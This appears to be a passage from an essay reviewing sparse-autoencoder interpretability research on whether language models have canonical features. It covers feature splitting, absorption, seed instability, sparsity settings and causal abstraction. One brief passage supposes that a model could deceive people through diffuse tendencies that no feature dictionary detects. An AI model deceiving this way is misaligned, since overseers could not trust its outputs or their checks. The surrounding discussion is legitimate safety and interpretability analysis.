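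In other cases, narrow latents combined parts of several broad ones, so the dictionaries did not form a strict hierarchy. One wide dictionary had over a hundred latents mainly for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Bricken and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. The sparsity penalty might have forced the SAE to merge "the" and the subject into one latent per combination. Or the model itself might use the combinations. A combined representation lets the model favour the nouns that follow "the" in physics specifically, whereas separate representations could only add the words likely after "the" to the words common in physics. They thought the second reason was at least partly true. If both are, the number of latents reflects both the model's representations and the sparsity penalty.

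### Whether there is a true number of features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which an SAE would return if its dictionary size were unlimited. On this view, these "true features" come in tight clusters, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with one latent. The single base64 latent would then be a summary of several true features, and choosing too small a dictionary would do little harm.

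The conjecture needs some limit on the dictionary, because the SAE loss does not supply one. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for every activation vector in the training data, pointing in exactly that vector's direction. It rebuilds each vector $x$ perfectly with one active latent, at a penalty proportional to the vector's length $\lVert x\rVert$. Leave aside the decoder's offset and the problem of training an encoder to choose the right latent. Any other dictionary that rebuilds $x$ exactly must pay at least as much, since for directions $d_i$ of length one and activations $f_i \geq 0$,

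$$\lVert x\rVert=\Bigl\lVert\sum_i f_i d_i\Bigr\rVert\le\sum_i f_i .$$

So with unlimited width, the loss is lowest for a dictionary that has memorised its data. Such a dictionary would be useless on new text, and nobody would call its latents the model's true features. A realist can rule it out by adding the dictionary's own length to the loss, much as Dennett requires the receiver's list of names to count towards the length of a message. But then the number of features depends on how we count that length. Bricken and colleagues had tried using total information, and it had not given them the dictionary they wanted.

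But later in the same paper they wrote that on some versions of the theory the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question. A model might represent some properties as continuous shapes rather than separate directions. For example, eight detectors or eighty could cover the full circle of curve orientations, and it makes little sense to ask which number is correct. If someone kept widening an SAE applied to such a shape, its features could keep splitting.

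### Wider dictionaries for a production model

The following year, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving around 12 million that did.

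Latents continued to split at this scale. San Francisco had one latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The wider dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one. A wider dictionary therefore sometimes adds new subjects as well as dividing old ones, which does not fit the simple view that it shows the same features in finer detail.

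Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in their widest dictionary. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found. That follows if the model needs a separate direction for each borough it knows. But they also pointed out that a model can identify something by combining broader properties. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A missing latent might therefore mean that the search was incomplete or that the model has no separate feature for that borough.

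A concept's frequency in text predicted well whether it had a latent. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion latents in use to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. The SAEs and the model were trained on similar text, so the researchers could not tell whether the frequency that mattered was the one in the SAEs' training text or the one in the model's. If it was the one in the SAEs' text, the list of features depends partly on the text the investigator used to train the SAEs.

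In "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024), Anthropic researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. In the same passage, they wondered whether "all the features" was the right way to frame the problem.

### The strong feature hypothesis

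By 2024 some interpretability researchers worried that the search was relying on more than its evidence supported. The view that troubled them, which they called the strong feature hypothesis, combines three assumptions that people often accept as a package:

- **Linear representation, in its strong form.** Everything the network represents, and not merely a good deal of it, corresponds to a direction.
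- **Superposition.** A layer can hold many more such directions than it has dimensions.
- **Monosemanticity.** Each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand without reference to the rest of the network.

The strong linear assumption, superposition and monosemanticity together imply that a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe the model completely. The linear assumption ensures that nothing is left out, superposition makes room for all the entries, and monosemanticity lets us read them one at a time. Anyone who hopes to prove a model safe by checking every feature needs such a complete description. The evidence from dictionaries includes hundreds of good examples, but it mainly supports the weaker claim that many understandable properties have directions, and it doesn't show that everything else in the model is of the same kind.

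Monosemanticity is the least secure of the three. It is unclear whether greyhounds need a separate entry from dogs and, if they do, whether "dog" is still simple or a compound of breeds. A network could also have a well-defined variable that has no meaning in terms of the input. A counter that tracks how many times a step has run has a clear role in a program, but someone who only looked at which inputs made it large might never work out what it was.

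Labelling a feature "Arabic" can also leave unexplained how the network recognises Arabic. The label identifies where the result ends up, but the network might be checking for letters of the alphabet or responding to grammar, and the feature would get the same label either way. A large enough catalogue of features risks having the same fault as the number system of Funes, a man with a perfect memory in a Jorge Luis Borges story. Funes gives every number its own name and cannot see why this defeats the purpose of numbers.

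### Explicit and tacit representation

The deeper objection, which comes from Dennett, is to the strong linear assumption. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a price, and tacitly if it is merely built to behave appropriately.

Dennett uses a regress to argue that tacit representation must exist. Suppose we explain how a chess player finds a legal move by saying that she consults a board in her head. We then have to explain how she finds a legal move on that board. An inner rulebook does not help, because something must apply the rules. The explanation has to end in a mechanism that moves knights correctly without looking up how knights move.

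The same goes for goals. A bacterium behaves much as if it were trying to spread its genes. Nothing in it represents that aim, but its separate habits together have that effect. AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, may be a similar case. If it prefers one move because a very deep search gave better results on average, we could find the preference recorded somewhere, but perhaps no single item that represents the reason.

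A language model could likewise mislead people through many small tendencies without having a direction for deception. It would then be a mistake to call the model honest because a complete dictionary of its features had no entry for deception. Researchers can still use dictionaries to find individual directions that affect deceptive answers, and such a finding is a discovery whether or not the dictionary is complete.

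However, the chess program is a less clear case than the bacterium. Its search assigns an explicit value to each position it evaluates, so the reason for its move is spread over many explicit numbers rather than absent. The example also shows only what is possible, not whether a particular language model keeps its goals in this form.

### The realists' best answer

A realist could have conceded nearly all of this, because privileged-variable realism does not require every variable to have a human label or every disposition to have its own variable. The counter is the program's own variable regardless of what an investigator is interested in, and the bacterium's habits may result from a definite set of chemical quantities. On this view, the objections rule out a complete catalogue of concepts but leave open whether the model has one correct set of variables.

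Realists could then point to results that are hard to explain as projection by the interpreter. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random start and trained a separate dictionary on it. They matched each latent in the first dictionary to the closest one in the second, and the median correlation between the paired latents' activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons. They also shuffled the entries of the first model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. They could make little sense of its latents, apart from those for single tokens, so training had put structure into the original model that the text alone did not supply.

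SAE training doesn't use information about what the model does with its activation vectors, so the latents' effects on the model's output were an independent check on their labels. The effects usually matched the labels. When the researchers replaced the MLP's activation vectors with reconstructions from the dictionary of 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With the widest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

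These results are strong evidence that latents are not arbitrary, but much weaker evidence that one set of them is privileged. The two models shared an architecture, a body of text and a method of analysis, any of which could have made their dictionaries agree. A more serious problem is that the tests cannot establish which dictionary width is right. The broad base64 latent and the three latents that replace it in a wider dictionary all respond to the right strings and support suitable predictions, so all four pass. Realists needed evidence that favoured one dictionary over others that also worked, but by 2024 they had only a conjecture about what unlimited width would reveal. Later researchers tested the assumption that one set is privileged more directly, by comparing dictionaries of different widths and seeds and by investigating which variables the model uses in its computation.

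## How the features found depend on the dictionary, 2024 to 2026

If a model has one correct list of features and SAEs find it, an investigator's settings should matter little once training is good enough. Between 2024 and 2026 researchers tested this by changing one setting at a time while keeping the language model fixed. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical. Its units must be unique, with no rival set; complete, with nothing missing that the model represents; and atomic, with no unit that breaks down into smaller ones. A set can have one of these properties without another. The two hand-made dictionaries of three directions in a plane were both complete, since either can rebuild any point in the plane, but neither was unique because the other was also complete.

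### Wider dictionaries

When Anthropic researchers widened their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, some latents divided and others covered new subjects. To separate the two effects, Leask and colleagues added latents from wider dictionaries to narrower ones, a method they call SAE stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the added latent carries information that the narrower dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already had the information and the stitched dictionary now includes it twice. They call this kind a reconstruction latent and use it to replace its counterparts in the narrower dictionary.

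Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In their eight GPT-2 dictionaries, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. They chose this cut-off after looking at the data, and used 0.4 for two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

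By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were missing from the 768-latent dictionary. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrower dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower dictionary's error was 3.29 on text where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, a gap twice as large as the wider dictionary's. As the dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, the error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14, so there was no sign that even the widest was complete.

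The wider dictionaries had a different fault. Some of their reconstruction latents seemed to combine several narrower latents. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another dictionary's directions instead of on activation vectors. The dictionary had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE rebuilt each one from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system included a meta-latent for Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

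The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, which suggests that many latents in wide SAEs are combinations of latents in narrower ones. The sparsity penalty favors such combinations, like the latent for blue squares, whether or not they shorten the overall description of the data. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the wide SAE's latent directions, and the rest may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity setting and width, so the experiment does not show that the meta-latents are atoms.

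The narrow dictionaries were therefore incomplete, the wide ones contained many compounds, and no width in between avoided both problems. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the width to suit the task. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist and note that they studied only two models and no dictionaries with millions of latents.

### Changing only the seed

Dictionaries of the same width can also learn different features when only the random seed changes, which a difference in capacity can't explain. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different seeds. Because latents have no fixed order, they used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once for the encoders' directions and once for the decoders', and counted a latent as shared if it had the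 same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% were.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in a 768-dimensional space have an average similarity of about 0.03, ignoring the sign. But 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so even latents counted as shared can point in noticeably different directions.

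Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well which passages would activate it. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, fired on fragments of non-English words. Still, latents that recurred under more seeds tended to have better descriptions. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other dictionary. This share fell as seeds were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

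Agreement was lower for TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations, than for SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of penalised GPT-2 SAEs with fewer latents had found more than 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as they made the dictionary wider or allowed more active latents, and rose as they trained for longer.

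They attribute the disagreement to the shape of the SAE loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. If that is right, the disagreement is weaker evidence about the model than it seems, because SAEs that stop at different local optima don't show that there is more than one best solution. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will come to match one trained on all of it as the data grow, provided that four conditions hold. Both SAEs must have the same objective, there must be enough data, training must get close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same latents apart from their order. The last condition assumes the uniqueness that is in dispute.

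For Gemma-2-2B, they compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were already nearly as good, but only 2% of latents had a strict match in the larger run. At 50 million tokens, 29% had a match. One dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well as another while sharing few latents with it, and the usual checks reveal little of this difference. Latents that fail to recur may still reflect something stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable latents come from low-dimensional structure that SAEs trained with different seeds divide up differently.

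### Agreement that comes from the method

One response to unstable dictionaries is to change the training so that different seeds produce more similar dictionaries. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights, which shrinks a weight towards zero unless it helps the reconstruction enough. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the proportion of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict test across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%.

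The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents. With 40 active latents per token, 16,384 latents were live without the penalty and 1,699 with it. So about 600 latents recurred with the penalty, compared with at most 330 without it, but most of the rise in the percentage could come from the smaller total. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same features, but they did not train one. Paulo and Belrose's finding that narrower dictionaries agree more somewhat supports this suspicion.

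Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether adding a latent's direction to the model's activity changed the output as the latent's description would suggest. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. However, they could only test latents with a valid description. All 300 of the latents sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. Counting the other 115 as failures lowers the rate with the penalty to 8.0%, which removes most of the improvement.

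Stability obtained this way is weak evidence about the model, because a method can produce agreement by itself. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives the same answer on every run, apart from ties and signs, even when the data are random noise. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used a single seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, and they think this probably explains another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers.

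Stable latents would be better evidence if they also passed a test that the stabilising method does not guarantee they will pass, such as recovering known features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces a method that computes a sparse code separately for each activation vector. On artificial data, the method recovers the true dictionary almost perfectly. On real vision and language models, its results agree more between seeds than those of existing methods. That agreement could mean that these models also have a true dictionary, or that the method's assumptions are strong enough to pick the same dictionary each time from many adequate ones.

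### Absorption

When two dictionaries disagree, it is often unclear which is wrong, but in cases of feature absorption an independent check can show that a latent has failed. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how Gemma-2-2B represents the first letter of a word. They compared latents with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activation vectors labelled with the correct answers. This study found the S latent that stays at zero on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. The latent scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

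The missing information was in a latent for the word "short". Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's, about a fifth of the S latent's similarity, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing this latent made the model much less likely to give S as the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first took the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model therefore does use an S direction on "short", but the dictionary includes it in the "short" latent instead of the S latent.

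Absorption arises in training because it lowers the penalty on activations without reducing accuracy. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and are each present at strength 1. Two separate latents rebuild their sum with activations that add up to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty by about $0.59\lambda$ on every "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features. Their SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it absorbed one feature once another could occur only alongside that feature.

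They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect, say, deceptive text, but it is less clearly a problem for privileged-variable realism. The dictionary can be wrong about "short" only if there is a fact about the model that it gets wrong, and the intervention supplies one. But that fact is only that an S direction affects spelling, which a pattern realist can also accept.

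### Wrong sparsity levels

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE can also learn the wrong features when its number of active latents (L0) is too high or too low. They trained SAEs on artificial activation vectors built from 50 features with perpendicular directions, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures of features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

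With an L0 of 5, the wrong dictionary reconstructed the data better, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features. When only 5 latents can represent 11 features, the error is lower if each latent also includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own and subtracts a little of those that usually don't. A latent for French poetry, for example, might include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below its true level, the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum, so training that starts from it will move away from it.

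Researchers often rank SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity level, but in this experiment that ranking would have rejected the correct dictionary. The experiment also shows why disagreement between two dictionaries with different sparsity levels isn't enough to support pluralism. They may disagree because one or both have the wrong level, rather than because they are equally good descriptions.

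Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign that the sparsity level is wrong. Mixed latents overlap, so the average similarity between pairs of directions should be higher at the wrong level. In the artificial case, this average was lowest at an L0 of exactly 11. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also classified labelled text best near that level. By this measure, the many public SAEs with an L0 below 100 are too sparse.

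This is decent evidence that some settings are bad, but not that any single setting is right. The artificial data have a true L0 only because the experimenters set one. For one layer of Gemma, the measure was almost flat over a wide range of L0, and its inventors recommend it more for ruling values out than for choosing one. They also suspect a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues had found the cleanest latents in the same model at an L0 of about 25 to 100, depending on the layer, although results varied by letter and came from a different kind of SAE. So the best L0 may depend on what the investigator wants to classify, as a pattern realist would predict.

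### What an encoder can pick out

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that an SAE's encoder also limits which concepts its latents can isolate. In a standard SAE, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the activation vectors for three concepts cluster around the points 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A latent can isolate the first or last cluster, but any latent active on the middle cluster must also be active on one of its neighbours.

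TopK latents compete with one another, which gives their regions more flexible shapes. But a TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every input, so it suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. Some evidence suggests that real concepts vary in how many they take up. Truth may need only one direction, whereas earlier research found that the days of the week form a circle, which needs two.

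Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial clusters. Standard latents perfectly identified a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but scored at most 0.5 out of 1 on a cluster that no line could separate. In another test, five clusters filled between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK SAEs rebuilt a cluster well only when $k$ exceeded its number of dimensions. The group then designed SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to an activation vector's distance from a set of learned points. SpaDE identified both kinds of cluster perfectly and had the cleanest latents for ten classes of photograph in DINOv2, a vision model.

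They do not claim that SpaDE is the right SAE for every model. It assumes that distance separates concepts, and they tested it only on concepts that exclude one another, so that a picture of a fish is never also a picture of a church. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) extends the point to concepts that form continuous shapes. An SAE that treats concepts as directions captures such a shape with a group of directions whose combinations contain it, while one that treats concepts as points has to place landmarks along the shape. The two would list different features for the same shape, and each could succeed by its own standard.

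Choosing a suitable encoder is somewhat circular, because it requires knowing how the model arranges its concepts, which is what the SAE was meant to reveal. Investigators therefore need evidence from another source. In the artificial tests, the experimenters knew the clusters, so they could tell which encoder had missed something. Without such knowledge, we can only say that two encoders have produced different lists of features.

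### Splitting and absorption from the training objective

Several of these oddities follow from the training objective alone. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studies an idealised SAE loss in which the activations can take any non-negative values and no encoder computes them. He asks what must be true of a dictionary if no small change to the activations would lower the loss.

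Roughly, when any one latent is off, the others must still vary enough. For two latents, the condition uses the second one's activation, rescaled so that its average is 0 and −1 means that it is off. On inputs where the first latent is off, the range of this rescaled activation must include $-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two latents' directions. Two perpendicular latents pass if the second is sometimes above its average and sometimes below it while the first is off. For larger sets of latents, Dorrell's condition requires the corresponding list of negative cosines to be a weighted average of the rescaled activations on those inputs.

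Now let the first latent be "dog" and the second "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so its range is the single value −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate latents for a category and one of its members.

A dictionary can satisfy the condition in two ways. Feature splitting replaces the "dog" latent with one latent for each breed, while absorption keeps the "dog" latent but it no longer activates on labradors. Dorrell regards absorption as a special case of splitting, because the remaining "dog" latent now means "a dog of no listed breed". Both processes make the latents mutually exclusive, which lets them pass the test easily.

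A dictionary could therefore have latents for consent to surgery and consent to data collection but none for consent in general, even if the model represents consent in general. The number of latents a property gets can also change without any change in the model. Dorrell shows that a single quantity gets one latent if it is at its minimum on at least half of the inputs, and two latents with opposite directions otherwise, so an investigator could change the number by choosing different text.

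Real SAEs fit the theory well on familiar data. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to train the SAE. He found no violations there or on English Wikipedia, but he found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Violations also increased when he applied the SAE to layers further from layer 8. One latent picked out French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia it fired so widely that it was on whenever a certain grammatical latent was, which is the kind of hierarchy the objective rules out.

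Passing this test shows that training worked, but not that the latents are the model's own variables. Failures are more informative. A dictionary that is optimal for English text need not be optimal for French, even though the model's weights are the same for both. If a model has privileged variables, we would not expect them to change with the text an investigator chooses, although the text could affect which of them are active.

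With unlimited width, splitting can continue until the dictionary has memorised its data, but Dorrell finds that it can also stop earlier. Activation vectors on the same ray from the SAE's offset can share a latent, and those very close to the offset need none. On artificial cross-shaped data, an SAE with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. The stopping point depends on how the data are arranged and how strong the sparsity penalty is.

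His conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and he tested larger sets of latents only by sampling. The conditions apply to the idealised loss, not to any particular encoder. Even so, if a dictionary has no latents that form a hierarchy, we can't conclude that the model has no hierarchies, because the objective would have removed such latents anyway.

### Whether canonical units could still exist

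These results refute the claim that current SAEs find canonical units. Changing the seed changes which latents an SAE finds, so the latents are not unique, and the stitching experiments show that narrower dictionaries are incomplete. The conjecture that a wide enough dictionary would settle on the true features is especially doubtful, because the training objective favours splitting features further.

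These results do not refute the existence of canonical units. The artificial experiments assume something like them, since an SAE can only mix up or absorb true features if there are some. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not as a list of the features the model truly uses. That is good advice about the dictionaries we have, but runs that stop at different local optima cannot establish that no better dictionary exists. To show that, a pluralist would need rival dictionaries that are each as good as any dictionary can be, over a wide range of text, and that predict the effects of intervening on the model equally well.

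Realists still have the harder task. They can blame each disagreement on the wrong width, the wrong sparsity level, an unsuitable encoder or unrepresentative text, but they then need a standard for what would have been right. Reconstruction error cannot be that standard, because it can favour a dictionary known to be wrong. Agreement between runs cannot be the standard either, because the method alone can produce it. The standard would have to come from outside SAE training, and the most promising source is the model's own computation.

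## Whether the model itself computes with the features found, 2021 to 2026

Privileged-variable realists can look for the missing standard in what a model's later layers do with an activation vector. On this causal version of their view, the model's own variables are the ones those layers use, no matter how well another code compresses the vectors.

A hypothetical network of sixty layers draws animals on request. The first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers, such as the animal's size, furriness and tail length. The other thirty turn those numbers into a picture. Nothing in the drawing layers is specific to giraffes, because they work only with the fifty numbers. But an SAE trained on activation vectors from those layers might well have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a wider one might add "fat giraffe".

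The sparsity penalty favours a dictionary of animals over a dictionary of attributes because a drawing needs only one active latent from the former but about fifty from the latter. It favours a single latent for blue squares for the same reason. The animal dictionary may capture a real pattern in Dennett's sense, but it is a poor account of how the network draws. If we set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network will draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns and the animal dictionary has no latent for them. With only three possible values per attribute, there would be $3^{50} \approx 7\times10^{23}$ combinations, and no list of animals could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

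A defender of SAEs can reply that this network performs only one task, while a language model performs many, only a few of them on any one passage. Animal attributes would be irrelevant to most text about Latin grammar or computer code, so they would be sparse across the text as a whole. An SAE of limited width might then do better with fifty latents for attributes than with a thousand for individual animals. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on the SAE's width, and it gives us no way to tell whether a particular latent is more like "tail length" or "giraffe".

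Decoding a feature from a network does not show that the network uses it either. A probe could easily identify giraffes from the fifty attributes, although the drawing layers never use that category. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between information a system represents and information it uses. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Researchers therefore need to intervene on a network to find out which variables it uses.

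### Causal abstraction on a small circuit

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes how a more complicated system works. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise.

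An obvious algorithm has two inner variables. $B_1$ is 1 if the objects in the first pair are the same and 0 if they differ, and $B_2$ does the same for the second pair. The answer is "yes" when $B_1 = B_2$.

Now take a small network, simplified from one that Geiger and his co-authors built by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ are each 0 or 1, and it has four hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

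The output is $y = |(h_1+h_2)-(h_3+h_4)|$, and $y=0$ means "yes". No neuron is labelled $B_1$, so an investigator must propose a map from the neurons to the algorithm's variables. One such map sets $B_1$ to 1 when $h_1 = h_2$ and to 0 otherwise, and sets $B_2$ in the same way from $h_3$ and $h_4$.

An interchange intervention tests this map by copying activations from one run of the network into another. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0) both pairs match and the network outputs "yes". On (1, 0, 0, 0) the first pair differs, so $h_1=1$ and $h_2=0$. If we copy these values into the run on (1, 1, 0, 0) and leave $h_3$ and $h_4$ alone, the output becomes $|1-0|=1$, or "no". The corresponding change to the algorithm, copying $B_1=0$ into a run where $B_2=1$, also gives "no", so the trial counts as a success.

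The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of trials in which the network and the algorithm agree. With 16 inputs to copy from and 16 to copy into, there are 256 trials for $B_1$, and this map succeeds in all of them. A map that uses $h_1$ alone for $B_1$ succeeds in 168 trials, or 66%, because $h_1$ stays at zero when the first object is 0 and the second is 1.

Networks that learn the task by training are less neatly organized. In earlier experiments on one such network, Geiger and others found no sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. They found a match after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each variable corresponded to a group of directions instead of a group of neurons. An investigator trains the rotation to maximize the accuracy, then measures the accuracy on new trials.

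This test would expose the mistake about the giraffes. Copying tail length from one request into another should change only the tail. We can't copy "giraffe" in the same way, because the drawing layers have no variable for it separate from the attributes.

### Many explanations of one small network

High accuracy would be better evidence for privileged-variable realism if only one algorithm and one map could achieve it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this is the case in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

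They first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true" and an AND gate if only 2 does.

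They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and searching for neurons that matched those gates under interchange interventions. Even after they discarded redundant maps, they found 159 with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit. Preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow them to one.

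These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four noise-free inputs, so there are few ways to tell rival explanations apart. When the group trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Some circuits may also differ only in parts that don't affect the output, which could be true of the 3,209 circuits that the group found in the final layers of a network for telling handwritten zeros from ones. But such differences cannot explain how two different algorithms both achieved perfect accuracy. Interchange interventions did not provide a reason to think that a network runs one of these algorithms and not the other, so that claim needs other support.

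### Perfect maps for untrained models

Early work on causal abstraction in neural networks, around 2021, matched each variable to a set of neurons, and later work allowed rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen without any limit on the map, apart from the requirement that it be reversible and treat each layer separately. They proved that under five assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task:

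- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, at every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct activation vector, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the vector and then compute the values the algorithm would have. It can also turn altered values back into a vector that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the investigator attributes to the network.

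Sutter and colleagues then trained maps of this kind on a sentence-completion task. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm's only inner variable records the order in which the names appear. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learn the task. Yet non-linear maps achieved perfect accuracy on models of every size before any training, when the weights were random. The untrained models cannot do the task, so they don't even satisfy the theorem's last assumption.

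It would be absurd to say that a random network already runs the algorithm. But the flexible maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that were absent from the maps' training data. In another experiment, on the task with two pairs of objects, no map could make the network match an algorithm that copies the first object and works out the answer from there. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps still being too simple.

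Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the largest model, their accuracy rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that linear maps find variables the model really has, but say they cannot justify it formally. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

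### Whether restricting the maps brings back the investigator's choice

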